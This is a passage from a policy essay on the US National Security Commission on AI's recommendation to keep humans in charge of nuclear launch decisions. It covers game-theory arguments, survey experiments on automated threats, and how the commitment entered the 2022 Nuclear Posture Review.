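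NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) already contained every part of the nuclear recommendation, including the pressure campaign, the endnote endorsing AI for early warning and the reference to The National Interest. In the two paragraphs that set out the proposal, the final version differs from the draft by one comma and a grammatical correction, from "are willing" to "is willing".

The text around the recommendation changed more than the recommendation itself. The draft had introduced five recommendations on strategic risk as "four recommendations." The final version corrected the count and added a table of risks, actions and objectives.

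The Commission also changed its language on autonomous weapons. In January it wrote that a global ban was not in the interest of the United States or international security. In March it changed this to "not currently" in their interest, which left a little more room to reconsider. It withdrew a statement that China had developed autonomous weapons and was spreading them to other countries, and wrote instead that China was pursuing more autonomy and exporting armed drones with autonomous functions. It also cut a sentence warning that AI systems might disregard threats to civilians.

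The draft called for a US-China security dialogue equivalent to the one with Russia. The final report instead asked for a "meaningful" dialogue that would include military, diplomatic and security officials from both sides. The commissioners, or people who commented on the draft, may have feared that China would agree to talks and then send people with no authority over its forces.

These edits show that someone went through the chapter closely between January and March. The nuclear paragraphs were not changed, which suggests that they caused little disagreement at that stage. The edits don't show whether there was disagreement before January.

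### What the Commission heard about China

The Commission could at least cite a published article for Russia, but for China it relied on the hesitation of Chinese participants in Track II dialogues. It gave no source for that hesitation and did not identify the dialogues, the participants or the question the Americans had asked.

At least one such dialogue was public. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had held talks on AI and security since October 2019. Two leading participants, the retired US general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, published an essay on the subject in December 2020. The Commission did not say whether it had this dialogue in mind.

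It also called the Chinese participants "China's representatives", which is misleading, since Track II talks are unofficial. A professor or retired officer who declines to promise something on Beijing's behalf may lack the authority to do so. Chinese officials are also secretive about nuclear command in general, and an expert might avoid the subject for that reason alone. The hesitation is therefore only slight evidence that China plans to automate launches.

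Elsewhere in the same chapter, the Commission was more hopeful about the talks. Chinese experts had taken an active part in several dialogues on the safety of military AI over the previous year, which it thought might signal that China wanted formal talks between governments. Both observations can be true, since Chinese experts may have been happy to discuss safety in general but unwilling to commit their government on nuclear weapons. But readers could not check either observation, and the Commission proposed to condemn China internationally if it refused a commitment that, as far as the public record showed, no American official had yet formally requested.

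### Who wrote it?

No commissioner or staff member seems to have publicly described how the recommendation was written. The interim report lists the Commission's staff, from executive director Yll Bajraktari down, but not which of them worked on nuclear questions. In testimony to Congress in March 2021, vice chair Robert Work described the proposal but did not say where the Commission got the idea.

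By November 2019, NSCAI had consulted RAND, CNAS, Shanahan's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and more than 100 other organizations. The 16 advisers it named included Horowitz, Scharre and Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology. So the Commission was in touch with several of the main participants in the debate more than a year before it published the recommendation.

At the CNAS event on March 5, 2021, four days after the final report came out, Scharre disclosed that he and Horowitz had been consultants to the Commission, but declined to take credit for its work. Horowitz said the Commission had asked for their views and then "wrote whatever they wanted at the end of the day". He said he was "very pleased" to see some of the ideas from their January paper in the chapter, and added that the Commission had picked them up based on its own research.

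The most direct evidence available shows only that Horowitz and Scharre, who favored a human-control pledge, advised the Commission, and that the Commission recommended one. Their published paper probably wasn't the original source, because it came out in the same month as the Commission's draft. The paper and the recommendation more likely grew out of the same discussions. The Commission could also have thought of the idea without Horowitz and Scharre, since Shanahan had already said much the same in public and the Arms Control Association's experts were asking for something broader.

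The discussion at CNAS shows why people in this circle liked the idea. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called it "a complete no brainer" for the present, though perhaps worth revisiting in 10, 20 or 30 years. Toner noted that Shanahan had already said it but was only one general, and that more senior people needed to say it louder. Scharre saw it as a minimum test and did not see how rival governments would agree on anything harder if they would not agree even to a nonbinding statement that machines shouldn't make launch decisions.

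Horowitz gave a more tactical reason. The United States rarely promises not to do things, and this promise might make it easier later to resist "when other countries want stuff the U.S. doesn't want to do".

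## Could a pledge that nobody can verify reduce the danger?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence thought its pledge would reduce the danger in two ways. An American statement would calm rivals' fears of a surprise attack, and matching promises would give each country less reason to automate. It described the second effect as a response to "a classic prisoner's dilemma".

The first reason is weak. The second is better, but the Commission described it with the wrong game-theory model, one in which the pledge would have no effect.

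### Fear of an American surprise attack

A Russian or Chinese planner might fear that American software would start a war through an error or a misjudgment. The pledge addresses that fear. It does not address the fear that AI will find hidden Russian or Chinese missiles and that a President will then order a first strike, because a human would still be making the decision.

The planner would also have to believe the statement. The closest real test is the no-first-use pledge, a promise to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Narang and Michelini, 2024) found that adversaries believed the Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges only if relations were already fairly good or the pledging country's forces could not strike them first anyway, and these conditions rarely arose. Distrust was sensible in the Soviet case because military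 leaders secretly kept their earlier doctrine after Moscow made its pledge in 1982, according to Gural, in *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition*.

Comparing this pledge to a no-first-use pledge is a little unfair to the Commission. A country that is losing a war might badly want to break a no-first-use pledge, but the United States has little to gain from letting a machine decide on nuclear use, because its submarines could retaliate even after a first strike. A planner in Moscow could believe the American pledge for that reason, but could have reached the same conclusion from the submarines without any pledge.

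The pledge would not help much with false alarms either. A Russian officer who sees what look like American missiles on a screen still has to decide whether they are real, and the screen would look the same whether a President or software had ordered the launch. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), a mathematical study of why countries arm, makes the general point that talk can ease doubts about another government's intentions but cannot fix an imperfect warning system.

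### Which game are the nuclear powers playing?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two nuclear-armed states each choose between restraint, which keeps a human in charge of every launch, and automation. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Higher is better, and each state's own payoff comes first. The second game, an assurance game, differs only in the payoffs when the other state chooses restraint.

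| Game | Own choice | If the other restrains | If the other automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Restrain | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Automate | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Assurance game | Restrain | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Assurance game | Automate | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that automates gets 4 rather than 3 if the other state restrains itself, and 2 rather than 1 if it doesn't. If a state believes the other will restrain itself with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from restraint and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from automation. Automation is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*, so a state would automate even if it trusted its rival completely, and reassurance would not change its choice.

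In the assurance game, let *p* be a state's estimate of the chance that the other side will show restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and automation is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. At an estimate of 30%, restraint is worth 1.9 and automation 2.3, so the state automates. If something raises its estimate to 80%, restraint is worth 3.4 and automation 2.8, so the state keeps its humans in charge.

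The 50% threshold depends on the numbers chosen. If being the only state to hold back were worth 0 instead of 1, a state would need to be more than two-thirds sure that the other would hold back too. A state needs more reassurance before holding back when misplaced trust is more dangerous.

The Commission argued that countries confident in each other's restraint "would have less incentive to develop such systems themselves". That is true in the assurance game but false in the prisoner's dilemma. The mistake is common, and political scientists have also used the term "security dilemma" loosely. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis's much-cited 1978 article, illustrates the problem with Rousseau's stag hunt, an assurance game in which hunters eat well if they all help to trap the stag. Yet the article also uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue that cooperation is more likely when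 each side expects it from the other.

A defender of the Commission could reply that governments deal with each other repeatedly, and that even a prisoner's dilemma can produce cooperation if each player can punish the other later. This depends on being able to tell cooperation from cheating, as Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. A state that automates in secret collects 4 in every round, while its rival keeps restraining itself because it never learns about the cheating.

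The assurance game may not be the right model either. In both games, a state whose rival automates does better by automating too, and the Commission didn't explain why that would be true here. If Russia automated its launches, the United States would face a higher risk of accidental war, but an American dead hand would add a second source of accidents without removing the first. On that view, Washington should keep humans in charge whatever it expects Moscow to do, and a Russian promise wouldn't change how the United States launches its own weapons.

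The link is more plausible for a country with few missiles and little warning time. Its leaders might think they would have no time to decide anything themselves if a rival's machines could fire within seconds. So a pledge could work, but only on states that would rather not automate, fear that others will, and are close enough to automating that a promise would change their decision.

### How much does a promise tell a rival?

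Even in an assurance game, a promise may carry no information. The game theorist Robert Aumann noticed that each player wants the other to cooperate, regardless of what it plans to do itself. In the table, a state that intends to automate gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival automates. It therefore has as much reason to promise restraint as an honest state does, and a rival that understands this should ignore the promise.

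People in laboratories are less suspicious than that. In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) had students in Barcelona play games with this structure for small sums. Without messages, they cooperated 35% of the time. When one player first sent a written message promising to cooperate, both sender and receiver cooperated 94% of the time. In a prisoner's dilemma, senders promised to cooperate 80% of the time, but players then defected 90% of the time.

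Charness also tested a version in which senders made their choice before writing the message, and receivers knew this. Cooperation after a promise fell to about half, and the results did not differ significantly from those without messages. This version may be closer to the nuclear case, because any government can build a system before signing a pledge, and Russia already had Perimeter when the Commission proposed asking it for one.

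Other experiments give less reason for optimism. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that agreements are fragile when each player wants the other to cooperate regardless of what they plan to do themselves. Both players sent messages in their version. By Charness's account, 81% of the messages promised cooperation, but players cooperated in only 42% of their choices, compared with 19% without messages. Students playing for about $10 also have much less to lose than governments do.

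Baliga and Sjöström's model shows how talk could matter between wary governments. In it, nearly every government prefers that nobody arms, but a few would arm no matter what. Some others would arm because of the small chance of facing one of those few. That makes still others nervous, and under certain conditions the fear spreads until an arms race is certain.

Talk can nearly eliminate the arms race if the governments that always arm are rare enough. Peaceful governments send a friendly message, and so do the most aggressive ones, which hope to catch the other side unarmed. Governments in between send a hostile message because they mainly want to know what the other side will do, and being openly hostile lets them find out. The messages are informative because these governments are willing to admit that they are hawks.

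The Commission's planned pressure campaign would have punished that candor and given the hawks a reason to sign too.

Even without such pressure, the worst kind of government can send a friendly message. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler, who in 1935 agreed to limit his navy to 35% of the size of Britain's while signing treaties he did not intend to respect. Their more hopeful example is the 1963 test ban treaty, which they suggest both sides may have signed sincerely.

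### What could make the promise more believable?

A pledge gains some credibility when breaking it has consequences. A leader who publicly promises human control of nuclear use and then automates it loses credibility on other promises, but only if somebody finds out. Spies and intercepted communications might reveal a secret system. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August essay for War on the Rocks, suggest that governments announce in advance that they would respond to such intelligence with economic sanctions or other penalties. Joshua Schwartz is a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz advised the Commission and then worked at the Pentagon.

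Schwartz and Horowitz also want a binding treaty that includes more nuclear powers than the informal understanding between the United States and China. Each signatory would have to write the ban into its own law. Congress took a similar step in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which, according to AI Frontiers, calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. A law is harder to drop than a statement, and in the United States it gives legislators a reason to ask questions. A Russian or Chinese law would reassure Americans less, because leaders there can more easily ignore the legislature.

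Visible behavior may do more than a pledge that nobody can verify. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, a laboratory study of the prisoner's dilemma and two related games, found that seeing another player's past actions works better than hearing a promise when there is no good reason to believe the promise. For nuclear forces, this would mean publishing launch procedures or letting foreign observers watch crews practice. The United States already publishes a good deal about who orders a launch and how crews carry it out. Observers could confirm that people take part, but not that the system cannot launch without them.

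Verifying a pledge would take inspections, and the Commission knew it had no way to carry them out. In a separate recommendation, it asked the Defense and Energy Departments to develop ways of checking future agreements on AI-enabled weapons without exposing secrets about how the weapons work. It suggested, among other ideas, that weapons keep "authenticatable records of operation", meaning logs that outsiders could confirm were genuine. If a country suspected another of cheating, international inspectors could spot-check the logs in a challenge inspection.

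This idea suits drones better than nuclear launch systems. A drone flies many missions that leave records to inspect, but a nuclear launch system may never be used, so inspectors would have only exercises to look at. The logs might show an officer approving every simulated launch even if the system had a wartime setting that skips the officer. A government could also show inspectors one system and hide another. To rule this out, inspectors would need deep access to the software and equipment that control nuclear weapons. The Commission thought states would refuse such access even for conventional weapons.

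At the March 2021 CNAS event, Horowitz called verification "extremely tricky". Helen Toner was somewhat more hopeful about the long run. She described research on methods that would let a computer check one feature of a system without showing the inspector anything else, much as an airport sniffer dog checks a suitcase without anyone opening it. But she agreed that no great method existed yet. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research warned that governments could wait years if they insisted on being able to verify every step before reducing risks.

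Horowitz thought a declaration could be worth having in the meantime. He pointed to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system but has helped establish a strong norm against biological weapons. The precedent is mixed, since the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret weapons program. Horowitz said the lack of verification had perhaps made violations more likely.

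In an endnote on keeping autonomous weapons from spreading, the Commission also compared the problem with permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. It noted that the United States had shared this technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Both governments gained, because neither wanted a rogue Soviet officer able to use a bomb. The Commission wasn't sure that AI had an equivalent, since a device that makes an AI system safer might also make it a much better weapon.

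The pledge is harder to rely on without inspections than the locks on nuclear weapons were. The United States didn't need to inspect Soviet weapons to benefit from their locks, because Soviet leaders wanted the locks to control their own officers. A government that has chosen to automate its launches has no such reason to install a device that prevents automated launches.

### Why might a state automate anyway?

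In endnote 24 of the chapter, the Commission identified leaders who trust machines more than people as an exception. A dictator might worry that officers would refuse to launch, or that an officer with real authority over nuclear weapons could turn against the regime. Automation would solve both problems whatever other countries did. For such a leader, automating is the better choice at every value of *p*, as in a true prisoner's dilemma, the game the Commission named. Reassurance would therefore fail with that leader.

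Fear of losing the leadership in a first strike is another reason, and it was the one behind Perimeter. An American promise that only humans will order a launch doesn't make American missiles any slower or less accurate. Schwartz and Horowitz think that faster conventional war could make this fear worse, since a country that expects AI to help defeat its army quickly may also expect an attack on its leaders. They argue that nuclear states should instead strengthen the forces that would survive an attack. This would take far longer and cost far more than making a pledge, but it doesn't depend on anyone's trust.

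A state might also automate nuclear launch to make an opponent back down. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear crises to a game of chicken, in which two cars race toward each other and the first driver to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would bring devastating retaliation. The threat may be easier to believe if a computer will carry it out automatically, because the leader's fear of retaliation can no longer prevent the launch.

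If automating gives a state an advantage over a rival that keeps humans in charge, the state could gain more by automating alone than from mutual restraint. The right game would then be the prisoner's dilemma, and confidence that the rival will hold back would not make automation less tempting.

### Do automated threats work?

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this in *Delegating Destruction* with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if the alliance uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British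 and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. On average, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crossed Putin's line 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the ordinary threat. They were also more reluctant to cross the line, and 20% strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Even so, between 42% and 47% of each group supported crossing it.

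The wording may have contributed to this result, since the automated version stated outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence, and its counterpart in the ordinary version, for a second experiment with about 1,060 people in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible. They also seemed somewhat more willing to back down, but that difference was no longer statistically significant.

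In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament took part in a third experiment. Because the group was small, each member read both versions, in random order. Support for crossing Putin's line was about nine points lower when the threat was automated, even though the members put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both cases.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for this odd combination. Members may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for yielding to something unprecedented. The experiment doesn't show which is right. Members who saw both versions side by side may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research suggesting that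 designs of this kind are usually sound.

The automated threat had drawbacks for Russia too. In the first experiment, it raised the perceived risk of an accidental launch by more than 13 points, though members of Parliament saw no significant difference. *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), gives more attention to a third group, who read a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear use. Compared with this group, members of the public who read the automated threat saw Russia as more dangerous, were keener on military spending and were less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. A country that wins one crisis this way might face better-armed opponents in the next. But automation did not significantly change any of these views compared with the ordinary nuclear threat, so the explicit nuclear threat seems to have caused most of the backlash.

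In their August 2026 essay, Schwartz and Horowitz say the public was "over 13 percentage points" more likely to expect a Russian launch. They mention a sample of more than 1,000 people, so the figure probably comes from the second experiment. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and still think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use.

That caution seems right. The experiments measured how people in Britain would react to one imaginary threat, which is not direct evidence of whether Russian leaders would want such a system. Convincing opponents that the machine exists and is switched on may be the hardest step for a real government, and the experiments skipped it by attributing that information to British and American intelligence. A real government could not easily prove it without showing its opponents the code and perhaps the system's weaknesses. If automated threats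 work, governments also have a reason to bluff.

A government that uses automation to frighten its opponents has to tell them about it. If it had pledged to keep humans in charge, everyone would then know without an inspection that it had broken the pledge, or was claiming to have. The pledge might therefore make the threat more politically damaging for the government. Inspection matters much more for a system that a government keeps secret, as Moscow did with Perimeter.

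## How did the commitment get into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review?

The United States made a version of the commitment on October 27, 2022, nearly 20 months after the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked for it. It was one sentence in the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review and shared few words with the Commission's text. No official document appears to credit the Commission, so the case for its influence rests on the timing and on the substance of the commitment, which the Commission had specifically requested.

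### From March 2021 to October 2022

In May 2021 Pentagon officials, including Leonor Tomero, the deputy assistant secretary of defense who was to manage the review, told a Senate panel that it would begin soon and run into the fall (Leone, *Biden Nuclear Posture Review Starting 'Soon,' Running Into 'Fall'*). A department spokesman told Reif that it began in early July (*Biden Administration Begins Nuclear Posture Review*, 2021). The department planned to finish it early in 2022, together with the National Defense Strategy, its overall plan for the armed forces.

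In September the Pentagon removed Tomero and eliminated her position. Officials called it a routine reorganization, but Defense News' *Biden hit with backlash over removal of Pentagon's top nuclear policy official* (2021) reported that arms control advocates suspected she was purged for favoring nuclear restraint. Melissa Dalton, her former boss, took over the review. Richard Johnson, who worked on countering weapons of mass destruction, added Tomero's nuclear duties to his own.

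Mount (2022) argued in *The Biden Nuclear Posture Review* that the change left no political appointee at the Pentagon who was prepared to carry Biden's main campaign goal on nuclear policy through the review. That goal was a declaration that the sole purpose of US nuclear weapons is to deter a nuclear attack or retaliate for one.

The administration was divided over how far to reduce the role of nuclear weapons, but that division probably mattered much less for human control, because neither side had any reason to want machines making launch decisions. Admiral Charles Richard, the head of STRATCOM, thought the review should be "validation, that we like the strategy we have". Restating an old principle would be consistent even with that view.

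A draft had reached Biden by late February 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, and the next day The Intercept (2022) reported that the Pentagon would hold the review back until the crisis settled. The Pentagon sent Congress a classified version on March 28 and promised a public one, according to the Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2022). Young (2022), in *Biden's Nuclear Posture Review a Failure*, warned that the public version might be some weeks away, but it took seven months to appear.

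The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* and Arms Control Today's *Biden's Nuclear Posture Straddles Obama, Trump Policies* both give the war in Ukraine as the probable cause of the delay. The latter cites press reports that the invasion led the Pentagon to rewrite parts of the defense strategy. The March version of the review is still classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it already contained the sentence on human control or whether officials added it over the summer.

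### One sentence on page 13

The department wrote in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that the United States "will maintain a human 'in the loop'" and that this applies "in all cases". The promise holds "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", both those to start using nuclear weapons and those to "terminate" their use.

The department put the sentence at the end of a paragraph on accidental and unauthorized nuclear use, under a heading about managing the risks of escalation and miscalculation. It appears four pages after the review's "Declaratory Policy" passage, and is not in that passage or in the list of decisions near the front. Earlier in that paragraph on accidental and unauthorized use, the department explained that land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, that safeguards prevent mistaken launches, and that the President would have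 time to deliberate in the most plausible scenarios. It added that the United States can launch while under attack but does not rely on doing so.

The review therefore presents human control as another protection against nuclear war by mistake, not as a policy on AI. It never mentions artificial intelligence, though the department promised "advanced decision support technology" for nuclear command and control, which could easily include AI.

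Dalton had told a House committee in June 2021, before the review began, that one of the review's goals would be to reduce the risk of mistake and miscalculation. A commitment to human control therefore fit the department's plans for the review from the start.

### How the wording changed

The Commission's text covered only decisions "to authorize nuclear weapons employment". The department wrote "informing and executing", thereby promising a human at the critical points before and after that decision, from assessing a warning to the crews' carrying out a launch order.

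The department's promise is wider than the Commission's, most importantly on early warning. Both allow AI to be used there, but the department's requires a person to take part.

The department did not explicitly require a human to authorize nuclear use. It assumed that the President would decide, and promised human involvement in informing and carrying out that decision. The effect is much the same as an explicit requirement, because the President is human. The promise may even be harder to evade, since a President who gave software a standing order to retaliate would still need people to carry out the order.

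The review also added the word "terminate". The Commission's text dealt with permission to use nuclear weapons, not with the decision to stop using them. That decision would matter a great deal if a nuclear war lasted for days and leaders were trying to end it. The addition fits the department's wider strategy, because elsewhere in the review the department said it would try to end any such conflict "at the lowest level of damage possible".

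In other respects the new wording is vaguer. The Commission proposed prohibiting machines from making the decision, while the department promised that a human would be "in the loop", a phrase it put in quotation marks and did not define. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the Pentagon's 2012 definition of the phrase covers weapons that need a human operator to select specific targets and authorize attacks on them. It's not clear what that would mean for an early-warning satellite, which doesn't attack anything. A person can also be part of a process without having much influence on the outcome.

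"Critical" is just as open to interpretation. The department did not list the critical actions, so it can decide which steps need a human.

The statement doesn't mention AI, which avoids arguments about whether a given program counts as AI, although the Commission's phrase "AI-enabled or autonomous system" would have covered most older automation anyway. But the omission makes the statement less useful as the sign of responsible AI use that the Commission wanted, because a foreign official could read page 13 without realizing it relates to AI.

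The department also left out any call for Russia, China and the other nuclear powers to make similar statements. It did name "emerging technologies" as one of many subjects it was ready to discuss with China.

### Britain and France

Britain made a similar commitment before the review was published. In a strategy for military AI published on June 15, 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence promised that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in Britain's strategic systems. The ministry also strongly encouraged other nuclear states to make a similar commitment.

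The British text follows the Commission's plan more closely than the American one. In it, Britain names AI, leaves room for AI in nuclear systems, and asks other countries to join in. The phrase "political control" is Britain's own, though, and suggests the authority of elected leaders more than the work of operators and crews.

Six weeks later the two countries made a joint promise with France in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper dated July 29 for the 2022 conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. When the conference opened on August 1, the three governments said in a joint statement that they had already submitted the paper. The UK government published the statement as *Continued importance of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2022).

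In the working paper, they promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The American review contains the same eight consecutive words, from "for" to "executing".

The two texts share other wording. The three governments wrote of giving leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action", and the department used the same words about the President a few lines above its sentence on human control. Both texts also describe nuclear-armed states as having a "special charge to be responsible custodians". Officials must have written one text with the other at hand, or taken both from a common draft.

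The American draft probably came first. Biden had received it five months before the date on the working paper, and "decisions by the President" would have had to be changed to something like "sovereign decisions" before a British prime minister could agree to it. But officials could instead have negotiated the passage for the conference and then copied it into the review, which they had not yet published.

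| Text | What humans do | What the promise covers | Names AI? | Asks others to join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, March 2021 | Make the decision | Authorizing nuclear use | Yes | Yes, above all Russia and China |
| UK Ministry of Defence, June 2022 | Keep "political control" | Britain's nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, all nuclear states |
| Three-power working paper, July 2022 | Keep "control and involvement" | Critical actions in informing and executing decisions | No | Offers it for the conference to endorse |
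| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Stay "in the loop" | Critical actions in informing and executing decisions to start or end nuclear use | No | No |

### Was it the Commission's doing?

The Commission asked for a statement in the next Nuclear Posture Review, and the 2022 review contained one. The Commission's final report came out four months before the review began, so the officials in charge had time to read it.

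Some people from the Commission could also have brought the idea into government. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, joined the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. Michael Horowitz, the Commission's former adviser, joined the Pentagon in 2022. But this doesn't show that either man worked on the sentence. According to Mount, the National Security Council's senior directors for defense and for nuclear issues split the White House's work on the review, and Matheny's field was technology. The draft was well advanced when Horowitz arrived, although he could still have commented on the public version.

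Better evidence may exist. In September 2021, after Tomero's removal, Senator Ed Markey asked Biden to identify the people and organizations consulting on the review, including paid contractors. Such a list would show whether anyone from the Commission took part. The National Security Council directive that started the review might also show this, but it is classified.

The wording is slight evidence against the Commission as the source of the commitment. Officials who only wanted to carry out its recommendation could have copied the sentence it had supplied. Instead, they wrote one that left out AI and extended the promise to the parts of the process before and after the decision. The phrase "informing and executing" also sounds like the language of people who work on nuclear command and control.

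Those people could have got the idea elsewhere. The Arms Control Association had appealed to the Commission for human control of every nuclear decision, and its wording is closer to the department's than the Commission's own text is. A year later, on November 22, 2021, the association's executive director, Daryl Kimball, addressed the Pentagon's working group for the review, as recorded in *Comments on the Nuclear Posture Review to the NPR Working Group* (2021). He drew on a memo to the President from the association and about two dozen other experts. If automation came up at the meeting, the group could have got the idea without reading the Commission's report.

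Another possible source of the commitment is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which called for public statements of this kind a month after the posture review started. It had also long campaigned for a "fail-safe" review, an independent check of nuclear weapons, command systems and warning systems for anything that could lead to a launch by mistake. Congress ordered one in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2022, and the department mentioned it at the end of the section containing the human-control sentence. The drafters therefore had a legal reason to think about errors in nuclear command, regardless of their view of the Commission.

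The war in Ukraine may have supplied a motive. Russia was making nuclear threats, and the United States and its allies wanted to show that they behaved differently. In an essay in *Expert Commentary on the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (Payne, ed., 2023), Matthew Costlow, a former Pentagon official, counted eight uses of "responsible" and related words in the review's first three pages. The working paper for the treaty conference also had "responsible practices" in its title. Human control would have been an easy practice for the government to list, because it required no change to its forces.

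The department may not have needed any prompting to include the commitment. The three governments called human control "long-standing policy", much as the Commission had, but people who describe the same policy separately will say similar things.

It is reasonable to infer that the Commission influenced the Review, but this has not been established. Its bipartisan report to the government asked for the commitment to appear in the Nuclear Posture Review, and no other possible influence is known to have been so specific. The request quite likely helped, if only by reminding officials that the principle was worth stating. It is much harder to argue that the sentence would have been missing without the Commission, given how many other people wanted it and how little the government gave up by including it. The Arms Control Association's factsheet sets the Commission's recommendation beside the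 2022 statements without claiming that one led to the other.

### A quiet reception

Several of the organizations most likely to welcome the sentence on human control did not mention it when the review came out. In *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals*, Kimball (2022) criticized the administration for abandoning the sole-purpose pledge and for keeping a low-yield submarine warhead that Biden had once called a "bad idea". The article praised the emphasis on arms control but did not mention human control, although Kimball's association had pressed the Commission on that subject.

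The Nuclear Threat Initiative responded similarly. Its co-chairs, former energy secretary Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn, applauded the plan for a fail-safe review but did not comment on the commitment to human control a few lines above it. The Congressional Research Service left the commitment out of the two-page summary it prepared for Congress in December.

Costlow did not mention keeping a human in the loop, despite having perhaps the best reason to discuss it. The essay examined whether the review's policies matched its language about responsibility. Costlow credited the administration with listening to allies and opposing a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, and faulted it for canceling the sea-launched cruise missile.

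These writers were arguing about decisions that had divided Washington for years, and nobody in that argument wanted computers to launch nuclear weapons. The sentence was also easy to miss because it was deep in a paragraph about missile alert levels and didn't mention AI. The review came out a month before ChatGPT was released. By July 2026, the Arms Control Association's factsheet quoted the sentence as one of the main American commitments on human control of nuclear use.

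## What does keeping a human in the loop rule out?

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" without defining the phrase or listing the actions critical enough to need one. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had made the narrower recommendation that only humans authorize nuclear use. Both policies rule out a machine starting a nuclear war by itself. It is much less clear what they rule out when a machine advises the person who decides.

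Chris McGuire worked for the Commission and was at the White House by mid-2021. In *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, McGuire recalled suggesting a statement that the United States would not use AI for nuclear decision-making. Defense Department officials found the suggestion weird, but the promise "slipped into the review almost because they had bigger fish to fry". This is one participant's memory, but it is stronger evidence of the Commission's influence than the timing or the wording, because McGuire took the idea from the Commission into the White House.

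McGuire also called it "profoundly wrong" to sum up the recommendation as a ban on AI in NC3. McGuire thinks AI belongs throughout that system and only the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the President. The department's sentence also covers the actions that inform and carry out that decision.

### From warning to launch

The table applies both formulas to the steps of the launch chain. Each row describes something a machine might do, whether or not anyone plans to build it.

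| Step | What the machine does | Commission: humans authorize | Posture Review: a human in critical actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Discards readings it classes as false | Allowed | Disputed |
| Assessment | Declares an attack real with no officer confirming it | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Planning | Drafts strike plans for staff to edit | Allowed | Disputed |
| Advice | Ranks the President's options | Allowed | Disputed |
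| Decision | Orders a launch by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Decision | Carries out a President's standing order to retaliate | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Transmission | Sends a confirmed order to the forces | Allowed | Disputed |
| Launch | Fires missiles without a crew after the order | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Ending the war | Decides when to stop firing | Not covered | Forbidden |

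"Allowed" in the third column means only that the Commission's wording does not forbid something. The Commission wanted AI to assist with early warning, a much more limited role than deciding whether an attack is real.

The disputed entries depend on what "critical" and "in the loop" mean. In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, slides for a conference of the Pugwash movement of scientists, Herbert Lin (2025) accepted that the launch decision falls inside the loop. Lin then asked whether assessing early-warning information and recommending targets do too, and what "in the loop" would mean if the President learned about events only from screens driven by GPT.

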